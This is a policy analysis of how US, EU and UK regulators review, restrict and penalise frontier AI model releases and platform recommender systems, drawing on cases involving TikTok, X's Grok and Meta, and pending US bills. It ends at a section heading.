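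Publishing how long a review takes, what evidence it requires and which official is responsible would not help attackers, so the case for keeping the hacking tests secret does not apply to the review procedure. Without this information, a developer outside the selected group cannot prepare for a review.

In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, agreed the dates with the companies in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the timetable:

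| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| | Hire an external auditor |
| | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company hires its own auditor, as platforms do under the DSA, so the auditor has the same incentive to be lenient. None of the five items delays a release or lets an official block one.

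The testing centre has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Voluntary cooperation or licensing without a statute?

The White House maintains that companies make their own release decisions. After press reports that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had opposed licensing because he thought the biggest developers would control the regulator.

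This is legally correct for GPT-5.6, because no order prohibited OpenAI from launching the model to everyone on 26 June. Axios's source said OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic withdrew Fable, so fear of a similar letter may not be the main reason it cooperated.

Critics think the formal position hides how much control the government has. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now decide the standards for a model, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which amounts to licensing without authority from Congress. The think tank concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president holding this power alone and in secret.

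The critics' best evidence is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked him in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler said that any developer tempted to skip the order's voluntary route now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. A developer that has heard this and seen a competitor lose its main product for 18 days can hardly treat a government request as optional.

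The critics are therefore right about the pressure, but an approval law would have given companies protections they lacked in June. Under such a law, a developer knows what it must prove and how long the regulator may take, and it can appeal. Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Without one, a company cannot show that officials treated it worse than a rival, and Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over other matters.

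Some of the sharpest critics want the government to be able to stop dangerous models. The newsletter Transformer, which takes this view, calls the June action "arbitrary" and objects that it came only after customers had begun to depend on the model. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress create a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president.

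### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the proposals to put federal oversight of advanced models into law. The proposals differ mainly in who would test a model and who could stop its release.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power to stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Under dispute | The government could block a release; the company could go to federal court | Talks stalled in September |
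| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Licensed private bodies | The government could block dangerous models | Trahan issued the revised text in November, without her original Republican partner |
| MONITOR Act | Independent private bodies | No release without approval | New bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
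| AI Kill Switch Act | – | The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in July by one member from each party |

Senator Mark Warner has proposed an AI Safety Board that would have 45 days of access to a model, compared with 30 under the executive order. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

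The draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had the most powerful sponsors, since Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority. It would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

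A right to challenge a refusal in court would correct one of the main faults of the June letter. But the draft would also override state AI laws, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

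The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published text. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Commerce Department official license private bodies to assess the largest developers. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule would give assessors a reason to be strict that has no equivalent for auditors under the DSA.

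The July bill's standard is less strict than its procedure. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with an expected loss of $500 million would pass if the assessor accepted a forecast of $600 million in benefits, and developers tend to make large claims about the benefits of their products.

Its coverage test improves on the states' in one respect, because it would include many heavily funded start-ups that California's $500 million revenue test excludes. A "large" developer needs only $50 million in revenue over three years, but must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI. The private assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Officials could raise these figures and the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower them, so they could not extend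 the law to a dangerous model trained with less computing.

The July bill also treats the theft of a model's parameters, or the loss of control over a model, as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. State laws require companies to report these incidents only if they cause injury or death.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version keeps the private assessors and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though he and Trahan are still talking.

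Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities and require meaningful human oversight. In effect, it could stop a company from handing AI research over entirely to AI.

The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. By then, developers will probably have released several more generations of models.

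The AI Kill Switch Act deals only with emergencies. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The homeland security secretary could order developers to take these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. This power would have given the administration a direct way to shut Fable down in June, without a ban based on nationality. But it would apply to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, and Anthropic would have denied that the reported flaw made Fable one of them.

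Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority can hold hearings and bring a bill to a vote, but the bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

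## Reviewing recommender systems before they change

GPT-5.6 had a launch date, so US officials could ask OpenAI to hold it back. A large platform may change its feed several times a day, usually without telling anyone outside the company. Neither the DSA nor the Online Safety Act requires it to get a regulator's approval first. The closest existing control is the platform's duty to assess some changes in advance.

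### The duty to assess risk before launch

Article 34 of the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) requires very large online platforms to carry out a yearly assessment of what the Act calls systemic risks, and another before they launch any "functionalities" that will probably have a "critical impact" on those risks. The Online Safety Act has a similar duty for any significant change to a service's design or operation, which seems to be a lower threshold.

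The DSA sets no threshold for how large an effect must be to count as critical. The platform decides first, and the Commission can disagree, but it will often learn of the change only after launch. The EU courts would make the final decision. The term "functionalities" is also unclear. A chatbot or a rewards scheme is plainly a new function, but a platform that replaced the formula behind its feed could argue that users had gained nothing new. The Commission would have a good reply, because the article also covers risks from "algorithmic systems", but no court appears to have settled the point.

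Auditors have left platforms to set the threshold for an extra risk assessment. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that in the first audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer internal rules on when to carry one out. They did not say that any particular launch should have had one, which would have meant proposing a threshold. Google uses a standard form for these "off-cycle" assessments. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), its auditor, EY, recommended that the form state whether the new function had changed the service's overall risk. Without that statement, an official could struggle to find a completed form's conclusion.

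A platform can launch even a critical change without permission once it has assessed the risks and taken measures to reduce them. The Commission says that the platform must also submit its report before launch, but Article 34 does not require the platform to wait for a reply. If the assessment is missing, the Commission has grounds to open a case while people are already using the product, whereas an approval law would keep the product off the market.

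Google followed the procedure for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The Commission confirmed in August 2025 that Google had submitted an assessment before the EU launch (Ferrari, 2025, *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*). But AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group that had joined a complaint about the launch to the German regulator, could not tell whether or how Google had assessed the risks. Meta relaxed its content rules in January 2025 and later stated in its DSA reports that it had assessed the risks beforehand, a claim that Tech Policy Press noted was new. The EU could at least require platforms to announce on launch day that an assessment exists and publish a summary.

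### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched a separate app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins for tipping creators, according to Lacourt (2024), in *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. The European Commission feared that the scheme would encourage addictive use, including by children, because it suspected that TikTok had no effective age checks.

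On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. TikTok failed to do so, even after an extension, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings. The new deadlines were 23 April for the assessment, 24 April for TikTok's defence and 3 May for other information, European Interest reported. The Commission also announced that it intended to suspend the scheme through interim measures, which are emergency orders that apply during an investigation. The suspension could have come on Thursday 25 April, according to Foo's *EU threatens to suspend TikTok Lite’s reward programme*.

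TikTok suspended the scheme itself on 24 April, a week after the first request. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) describes how the case ended on 5 August. TikTok promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made both promises legally binding, so breaking either would breach the DSA and could lead to a fine. The case took 105 days and was the first the Commission had closed under the DSA.

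The Commission moved quickly because it could point to a missing document and did not have to prove that the scheme was addictive. TikTok also had little to lose, since the scheme was new, ran in two countries and could end without any change to the main app. A platform would fight much harder to keep a ranking formula that brings in most of its revenue. Because the case ended in promises, the Commission never ruled on whether TikTok had broken the law or what "critical" means.

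### Grok and X's new recommender

X has been adding features based on xAI's Grok model to its platform since 2024. Users could ask Grok to write text, create images and explain posts, and X made it free to everyone that December, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The Commission sent X questions about Grok in September 2025, some of them about antisemitic content it had generated. Around the end of the year, people used Grok to undress and sexualise real people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

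X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers and then announced other measures. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a Commission official said that these had not convinced the Commission. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a separate report before deploying the functions with a critical impact.

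The Commission put this second question to TikTok, but it is harder to answer for X. TikTok launched one scheme in one month, whereas X added Grok in several steps and could argue that no single step was critical. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual assessment reports assessed Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She examined the legal and technical links between the two services and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. If a platform can decide that a product falls outside its assessments, it never has to consider whether adding that product was critical.

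The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in December 2026, avoids that argument by prohibiting the function itself. Vergnolle doubts that adding new rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones.

Also on 26 January, the Commission extended an investigation opened in December 2023 to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender. PPC Land says the new design relies on machine-learning predictions instead of features chosen by hand. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the recommender's systemic risks under the DSA, including any from the switch. Its announcement raises the possibility of a missing pre-launch report only for Grok's functions, so it is unclear whether the Commission thinks replacing an entire ranking model requires such a report.

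In X's first DSA audit, FTI Consulting had already found basic gaps in how X assessed its recommender's influence on these risks, according to Albert. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission was still investigating, and replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. In line with its industry group's guidance, BDO gave no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating.

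Both inquiries were still open in early December 2026, the Grok case after ten months and the recommender case after almost three years. The Commission does not appear to have published preliminary findings or ordered interim measures on either subject. X's €120 million fine of December 2025 concerned other duties. The Commission accepted X's proposed corrections in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support, as Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

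In Britain, Ofcom opened its own investigation in January and by October was deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

The Commission threatened to suspend TikTok Lite's rewards scheme within days over a suspected danger, but it has only mentioned interim measures as a possibility for Grok, even though it thought harm had already happened. X's changes to the tool may partly explain the difference. Albert, writing before the Grok case opened, attributed the slow enforcement of these duties to their complexity and the expected backlash from American companies and the Trump administration.

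### A thousand changes a year

Suppose a platform makes 1,000 ranking changes a year and each takes one official five days to review. Reviewing them all would take 5,000 staff-days, or about 23 full-time reviewers working 220 days a year. If all nineteen services that the Commission first designated changed their systems as often, the Commission would need about 430 reviewers.

Hiring them would not solve the problem. The platform makes about 19 changes a week, so the feed officials examine is out of date by the time they finish a review. An approved change might also behave differently when combined with the others.

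Reviewing only the 20 largest changes would take 100 staff-days, less than half of one reviewer's year. Officials could spend 20 days on each and still need fewer than two people. They would first have to identify the 20 largest. If the platform submitted a one-page form for every change and an official spent 15 minutes on each form, screening would take another 250 hours, or about 33 working days.

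The other 980 changes would go unreviewed, and their small effects could still add up to a large one.

### Which changes to review

| Reason for review | Example | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new objective | Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" | New weights that have the same effect under the old objective |
| A new type of model | X's switch to a Grok-based recommender | The same model retrained on very different behaviour |
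| New data | A feed starts to use people's location | Older data that reveal much the same thing |
| A new user group | A feed for adults opens to 13-year-olds | Children who were already using the adult version |
| A measured effect above a set size | Late-night use by under-18s rises by more than half a point in an A/B test | Harm that the test did not measure |

Officials can check the first four from a platform's launch documents before any user sees the change, but they can learn little from those documents about how much the change will matter. A measured effect is a better guide, though measuring it requires testing the change on some users. Review would then come after a small group had used the new version but before the full launch.

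Under a rule based on measured effects, platforms could also be tempted to run tests too small to find anything. Legislators can prevent this by applying the limit to the largest effect consistent with the result, which gives platforms that want to avoid reviews a reason to run tests large enough to measure the effect precisely. Suppose a test finds that late-night use rose by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of 0.6. The true rise could be 0.8 points, above the half-point limit, so the platform would need a review. A test with nine times as many users would narrow the margin to about 0.2 points. If it found the same rise, the highest plausible figure would be 0.4 points, and the platform could go ahead without a review.

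The Commission's case against TikTok suggests that these tests should measure signs of compulsive use. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded important signs of such use, including how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*). Both would be easy to include in an A/B test.

The list should also cover features outside the ranking system. TikTok Lite paid people to watch more, which could have increased viewing without any change to the feed. The Commission could publish the list now as guidance on what "critical" means. The guidance would not bind the courts, but a platform that ignored it would have to explain why.

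### Five ways to control the changes

| Option | How it would work | How a platform could evade it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with a waiting period | The platform reports a major change and waits 15 working days before launch | Describe the change vaguely or split it into small ones | Three weeks' delay for each change |
| Staged rollout with stop conditions | The change reaches 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, unless a measure of harm crosses an agreed limit | Choose measures that rarely move, or rush the stages | Slower launches, with the risk falling on the first users |
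| Mandatory comparison group | A random share of users stays on an older feed | Quietly update the older feed as well | Running two versions for a year or more |
| Approval for minors' feeds only | Major changes for under-18s need the regulator's consent | Treat teenagers as adults | More age checks and slower improvements |
| Approval of the testing process | The regulator approves how the platform tests and decides, then inspects a sample of changes | Follow the procedure on paper | A large initial review and regular inspections |

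A waiting period is useful only if the regulator can object to the launch before it ends. The scheme would then work like the American drug law of 1938, which let a company go ahead if officials did not object in time. Fifteen days is enough to read the platform's test results but not to run a new experiment. To discourage platforms from splitting a change into smaller ones, the law could treat all changes made for the same purpose within six months as one.

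Staged rollout would probably burden platforms least, because many already try changes on a small share of users. On a platform with 10 million teenage users in the EU, a 1% stage would include 100,000 of them, enough to detect a half-percentage-point rise in late-night use by comparison with a similar group. If the platform stopped the rollout at that stage, the change would keep about 500 extra teenagers up each night instead of 50,000. A two-week stage would still miss habits that take months to form.

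A platform should pick the users for each stage of a rollout at random. Google brought AI Overviews to a few EU countries in early 2025 and to all except France by October, a slow rollout that the European Parliament's research service attributes to regulatory reasons (EPRS, 2025). Launching country by country limits the number of people exposed but makes effects harder to measure, because the countries differ in many other ways.

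A comparison group of users who keep the old feed, like the holdouts that some platforms already have, would show the combined effect of the 980 smaller changes without stopping any launch. The regulator could require a full review whenever the gap between the old and new feeds crossed a limit. People in the group should still get repairs that block illegal or dangerous material. Inspectors would need the group's change log to check that its feed had otherwise stayed the same.

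Requiring approval for changes to minors' feeds has the strongest moral case, since children are less able to protect themselves, but it fails if the platform does not know which users are children. TikTok Lite's rewards were for adults, yet the Commission worried about children using them. Ofcom found that some X users who had not verified their age could still see pornography, until X changed its systems. A law could require the more protective feed wherever a platform is unsure of a user's age, though that would push many adults to prove theirs. Only major changes should need approval. If every small improvement needed it, a platform might stop improving the feed that teenagers use.

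Approving the testing process would be similar to approving the change plans that American law allows for medical software. The regulator would settle in advance which effects the platform must measure, which results would stop a launch and who inside the company could decide to launch anyway. As a rough guide to the work involved, more than 40 Meta employees spent over 20,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work, supporting the first DSA audit of Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2024). A review of the testing process alone should take less time, because that audit covered many other duties.

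Officials could approve a change because it is well documented, without checking whether it is safe. Albert found that most DSA auditors had checked whether platforms documented their procedures, not whether the procedures reduced risk. Random inspections would help. If a platform had wrongly classed 5% of its changes as minor, officials who examined 50 at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one misclassified change. At 1%, the chance would fall to about 40%, so officials would need a larger sample or a penalty high enough to offset the lower risk of discovery.

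For most platforms, the best combination is probably an approved testing process and a permanent comparison group, with staged rollout for the changes the filters select. Approving changes individually is worthwhile mainly for major changes to minors' feeds.

### The case for review after launch

There is a good argument for reviewing most feed changes only after launch. Nobody can reliably predict the effects of a ranking change from its code, and a platform can usually reverse the change itself within hours. A compulsory wait would also delay repairs, such as a change that stops the feed from recommending self-harm videos. An official who can veto ranking changes also has some influence over what news people see. A US House committee already calls the DSA a tool of censorship, as datalawgy notes, and a veto would give that accusation more substance than a duty to assess risk does.

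Some harms emerge only after particular people have used a recommender for a long time. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce a "rabbit hole" effect in its recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the feed may respond to a user's earlier choices with one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. Each video might look harmless alone, and the sequence depends on what the person has watched, so a reviewer could easily miss the problem before launch.

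The same case shows how slow later review can be. The Commission opened its first investigation of TikTok in February 2024. It took almost two years to reach preliminary findings on addictive design and nearly nine months more for those on rabbit holes, and TikTok can still contest both. Teenagers used the feed throughout this period. Reversing a change may not undo its effects, as the experiment on X's algorithmic feed suggests. Review after launch is the better default for routine changes, but only if the regulator already has the change logs and comparison groups it needs to act within weeks. It is much less suitable for a new ranking model or a feed newly opened to children, where the platform has months to prepare and a short delay would do little harm.

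## Ordering changes, restrictions and withdrawal

A regulator that lets a system launch without prior approval needs the power to order changes to it, restrict it or withdraw it from the market afterwards. The EU and Britain have these powers in law. By early December 2026, however, the European Commission had not made a final decision that a platform's ranking broke the DSA, and it does not appear to have ordered any change to an AI model.

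### From agreed commitments to blocking

The table lists the EU's corrective powers, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | What the regulator must show | Speed | Does an appeal suspend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments (DSA Article 71, AI Act Article 93) | Concerns serious enough for the company to make an offer | Months to years | Unlikely to arise, because the company agreed |
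| Interim measures (DSA Article 70) | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users | Days or weeks | Only if a court agrees |
| Design order (DSA Article 73) | A breach | Two years or more so far | Only if a court agrees |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model (AI Act Article 93) | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Untested | Only if a court agrees |
| Fine (DSA Article 74, AI Act Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | With or after the final decision | Only if a court agrees, though a bank guarantee can usually replace payment |
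| Blocking (DSA Article 82) | Serious harm that no other power has stopped, and a crime that threatens life or safety | Needs a national court | Depends on national law |

Commitments are the quickest way to end a case, because the Commission does not have to prove a breach. The company proposes changes and the Commission makes them binding, as it did with TikTok Lite. If the company breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the case and fine it. But the case ends without a ruling, so other platforms learn little about what the law requires.

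Under Article 70, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the Commission can order interim measures only in emergencies and only in proceedings that could end in a finding of breach. The measures last for a fixed period. The Commission threatened to use them against TikTok Lite's rewards scheme but does not appear to have ordered any so far.

A design order normally comes at the end of a case. The usual sequence is requests for information, a formal investigation, preliminary findings and a final decision (Peers, 2026). The preliminary findings set out the Commission's accusations. The company can read the file and reply, but does not yet have to change anything. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case (datalawgy).

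Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, as the Act defines it, only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article attaches no such condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, even though these measures are harsher. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

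A company that appeals against a Commission decision must usually obey it in the meantime. To have the decision suspended, it must show an arguable case and an urgent need to avoid serious and irreparable harm, according to a General Court order on the legal database BAILII. The court also weighs the public interest. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty under the DSA to publish an archive of its advertisements. The Court of Justice restored the duty six months later, because a suspension could have delayed the law's aims for years. Financial loss seldom counts as irreparable, so a company would find it easier to get an order to publish trade secrets suspended than an order to change a feed.

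Blocking a whole platform in the EU over the design of its feed is close to impossible. The Commission must first exhaust its other powers and then ask the regulator in the platform's home country to go to court. The court can restrict access only if the breach involves a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety, which would not cover a feed that keeps teenagers awake. It can do so for four weeks at a time.

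Data protection regulators have restricted AI services much faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer notices and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The regulator could act quickly because it relied on privacy law and did not have to prove that the model was dangerous. This limits what other regulators can learn from the case, since a privacy order would not fit a model that helps people build weapons.

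### Three laws and one large company

| | DSA | AI Act (general-purpose models) | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed changes | Binding commitments | Binding commitments | Informal assurances to Ofcom |
| Emergency action | Interim measures | Interim measures under the July 2026 regulation | Interim restrictions ordered by a court |
| Ordinary changes | Order to end the breach, with an audited action plan for some duties | Order to comply or reduce a risk | Ofcom decision listing the steps to take |
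| Removal from the market | Temporary blocking by a national court | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Court orders against payment firms, advertisers, app stores or internet providers |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum for a company with €100 billion in turnover | €6 billion | €3 billion | €10 billion |

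The British figure assumes that all of the company's revenue qualifies, which it may not. The DSA also allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply with an order or commitment. For the same company, that is €100 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05, or about €13.7 million a day. Article 101 of the AI Act has no daily penalty. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which this company takes in about every five minutes.

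The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom the most useful powers against a company that ignores fines, as 4chan said it would. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising firms to stop serving a website or, if that is not enough, to order internet providers to block it. The court can act before Ofcom has proved a breach if a breach is likely and the risk to people in the UK is too great to wait. A company can appeal to a tribunal against Ofcom's own decisions, but an appeal apparently does not suspend them automatically.

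The AI Act sets the lowest fines of the three as a percentage of turnover, but it has the strongest express power over the product itself. Losing the EU market would probably cost a developer that depends on one main model far more than a fine of 3% of annual turnover.

### What the Commission has decided so far

The next table covers the main cases against X, TikTok and Meta. "Final" includes commitments that the Commission has made binding.

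| Company and subject | About ranking? | Status | Months since proceedings opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: paid checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' data | No | Final: €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | 24 |
| TikTok: advertising archive | No | Final: commitments, 5 December 2025 | 22 |
| Meta: reporting illegal content, appealing against moderation | No | Final: commitments, 30 November 2026 | 31 |
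| TikTok: addictive design | Partly | Preliminary, 6 February 2026 | 24 |
| Meta: addictive design | Partly | Preliminary, 10 July 2026 | 26 |
| TikTok: "rabbit holes" | Yes | Preliminary, 6 November 2026 | 33 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | No | Preliminary, 3 December 2026 | 31 |

The Commission has also fined two online marketplaces over illegal products, Temu (€200 million in May 2026) and AliExpress (€550 million in July). The closest it has come to a final decision on recommender systems was in June 2025, when AliExpress made a wide range of binding commitments. These included being more open about how its recommender system works, which requires AliExpress to explain the ranking but not to change it.

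The easier cases have finished first. An official can check directly whether an advertising archive is searchable, and the remedy is obvious. Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, reports that TikTok promised to show each advertisement in full and update its archive within 24 hours, and had up to a year to do so. Meta has four months to carry out its commitments, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Harm to mental health from a feed is harder to prove, because the Commission has to connect thousands of individually harmless videos with an effect on the people who watch them.

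### The fine on X

A remedy can take months even after a final decision, as X's case shows. The Commission found that X had misled users by selling checkmarks that looked like proof of identity, kept an inadequate advertising archive and obstructed researchers. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

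X then drew up an action plan for the archive and for researchers. In June 2026 the board of national regulators advised that the plan was insufficient, mainly because its audit measures were weak. The Commission still accepted it in July after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X must then submit an independent audit. Nobody outside the company will therefore be able to confirm the changes until early 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened the case.

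X and Elon Musk have each asked the General Court to annul the decision. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), these are the first challenges to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court. The department applied in September to support them. It objects to the Commission treating Musk's companies as a single economic unit and holding him personally liable along with X. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

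That dispute will affect future fines much more than this one. Suppose a platform earns €3 billion a year and its owner's other companies earn €97 billion. The maximum DSA fine is €180 million if only the platform's revenue counts and €6 billion if all the companies' revenue does. If the court rejects the Commission's approach, a rich owner could limit possible fines by keeping a platform in a small, separate company. California avoids this problem by counting affiliates' revenue.

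### TikTok's design cases

The Commission's February findings on TikTok concern features that keep people watching: infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised feed. It found the app's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for many parents. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to switch off features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system.

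Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". He notes that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025. If it reached that figure, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). That month it also issued findings on teenagers' public accounts on TikTok, including a setting that lets the feed recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

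The November findings deal more directly with the ranking itself. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. Officials chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", so that the case would be about repetition rather than removing content. Investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

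If the findings still stand after TikTok replies, other regulators will have a useful precedent for proving a case about ranking without the source code. But outsiders cannot yet judge the evidence, because the Commission is keeping its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

TikTok's risk report may be the easiest part of the case to attack. The company uses "dispersion" software to break up runs of similar videos that its rules allow but that could be harmful in large numbers. Isola found that the report does not state how much repetition the software tolerates. TikTok rated the remaining risk as "Medium", based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Those figures don't measure whether users still receive repeated permitted videos on the same sad theme.

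The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a ranking signal and to rely more on what users say they want. An order of that kind is easy to check but also easy to get round. TikTok could rank videos by whether people finish or replay them, which would reveal much the same thing. An order that set a result as well as a method would be harder to evade. For example:

> From 1 March, do not use viewing time, or any signal that mainly reflects it, to rank videos for users you know or estimate to be under 18. In any week, no more than 1% of these users may receive more than ten videos on a listed theme among any 50 recommendations in a row. Every month, give the Commission the data it needs to check this.

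The numbers are invented. Somebody would have to decide which videos belong to a listed theme, and the platform should not do this alone, since it could meet the limit by labelling fewer videos.

TikTok also shows how a comparison group can leave vulnerable users unprotected. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on TikTok's internal review of the case, which found that he was in a control group, about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent this kind of repetition. An order that requires a comparison group should therefore limit how long the company may withhold a protection from the group, and should exempt children once there is good evidence that the protection works.

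The Commission also proposed in September to put its conclusion into law. The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. With a general rule, the Commission would not have to prove the same harm again for each platform, but the Parliament and the member states have to agree to it first.

### A change of owner

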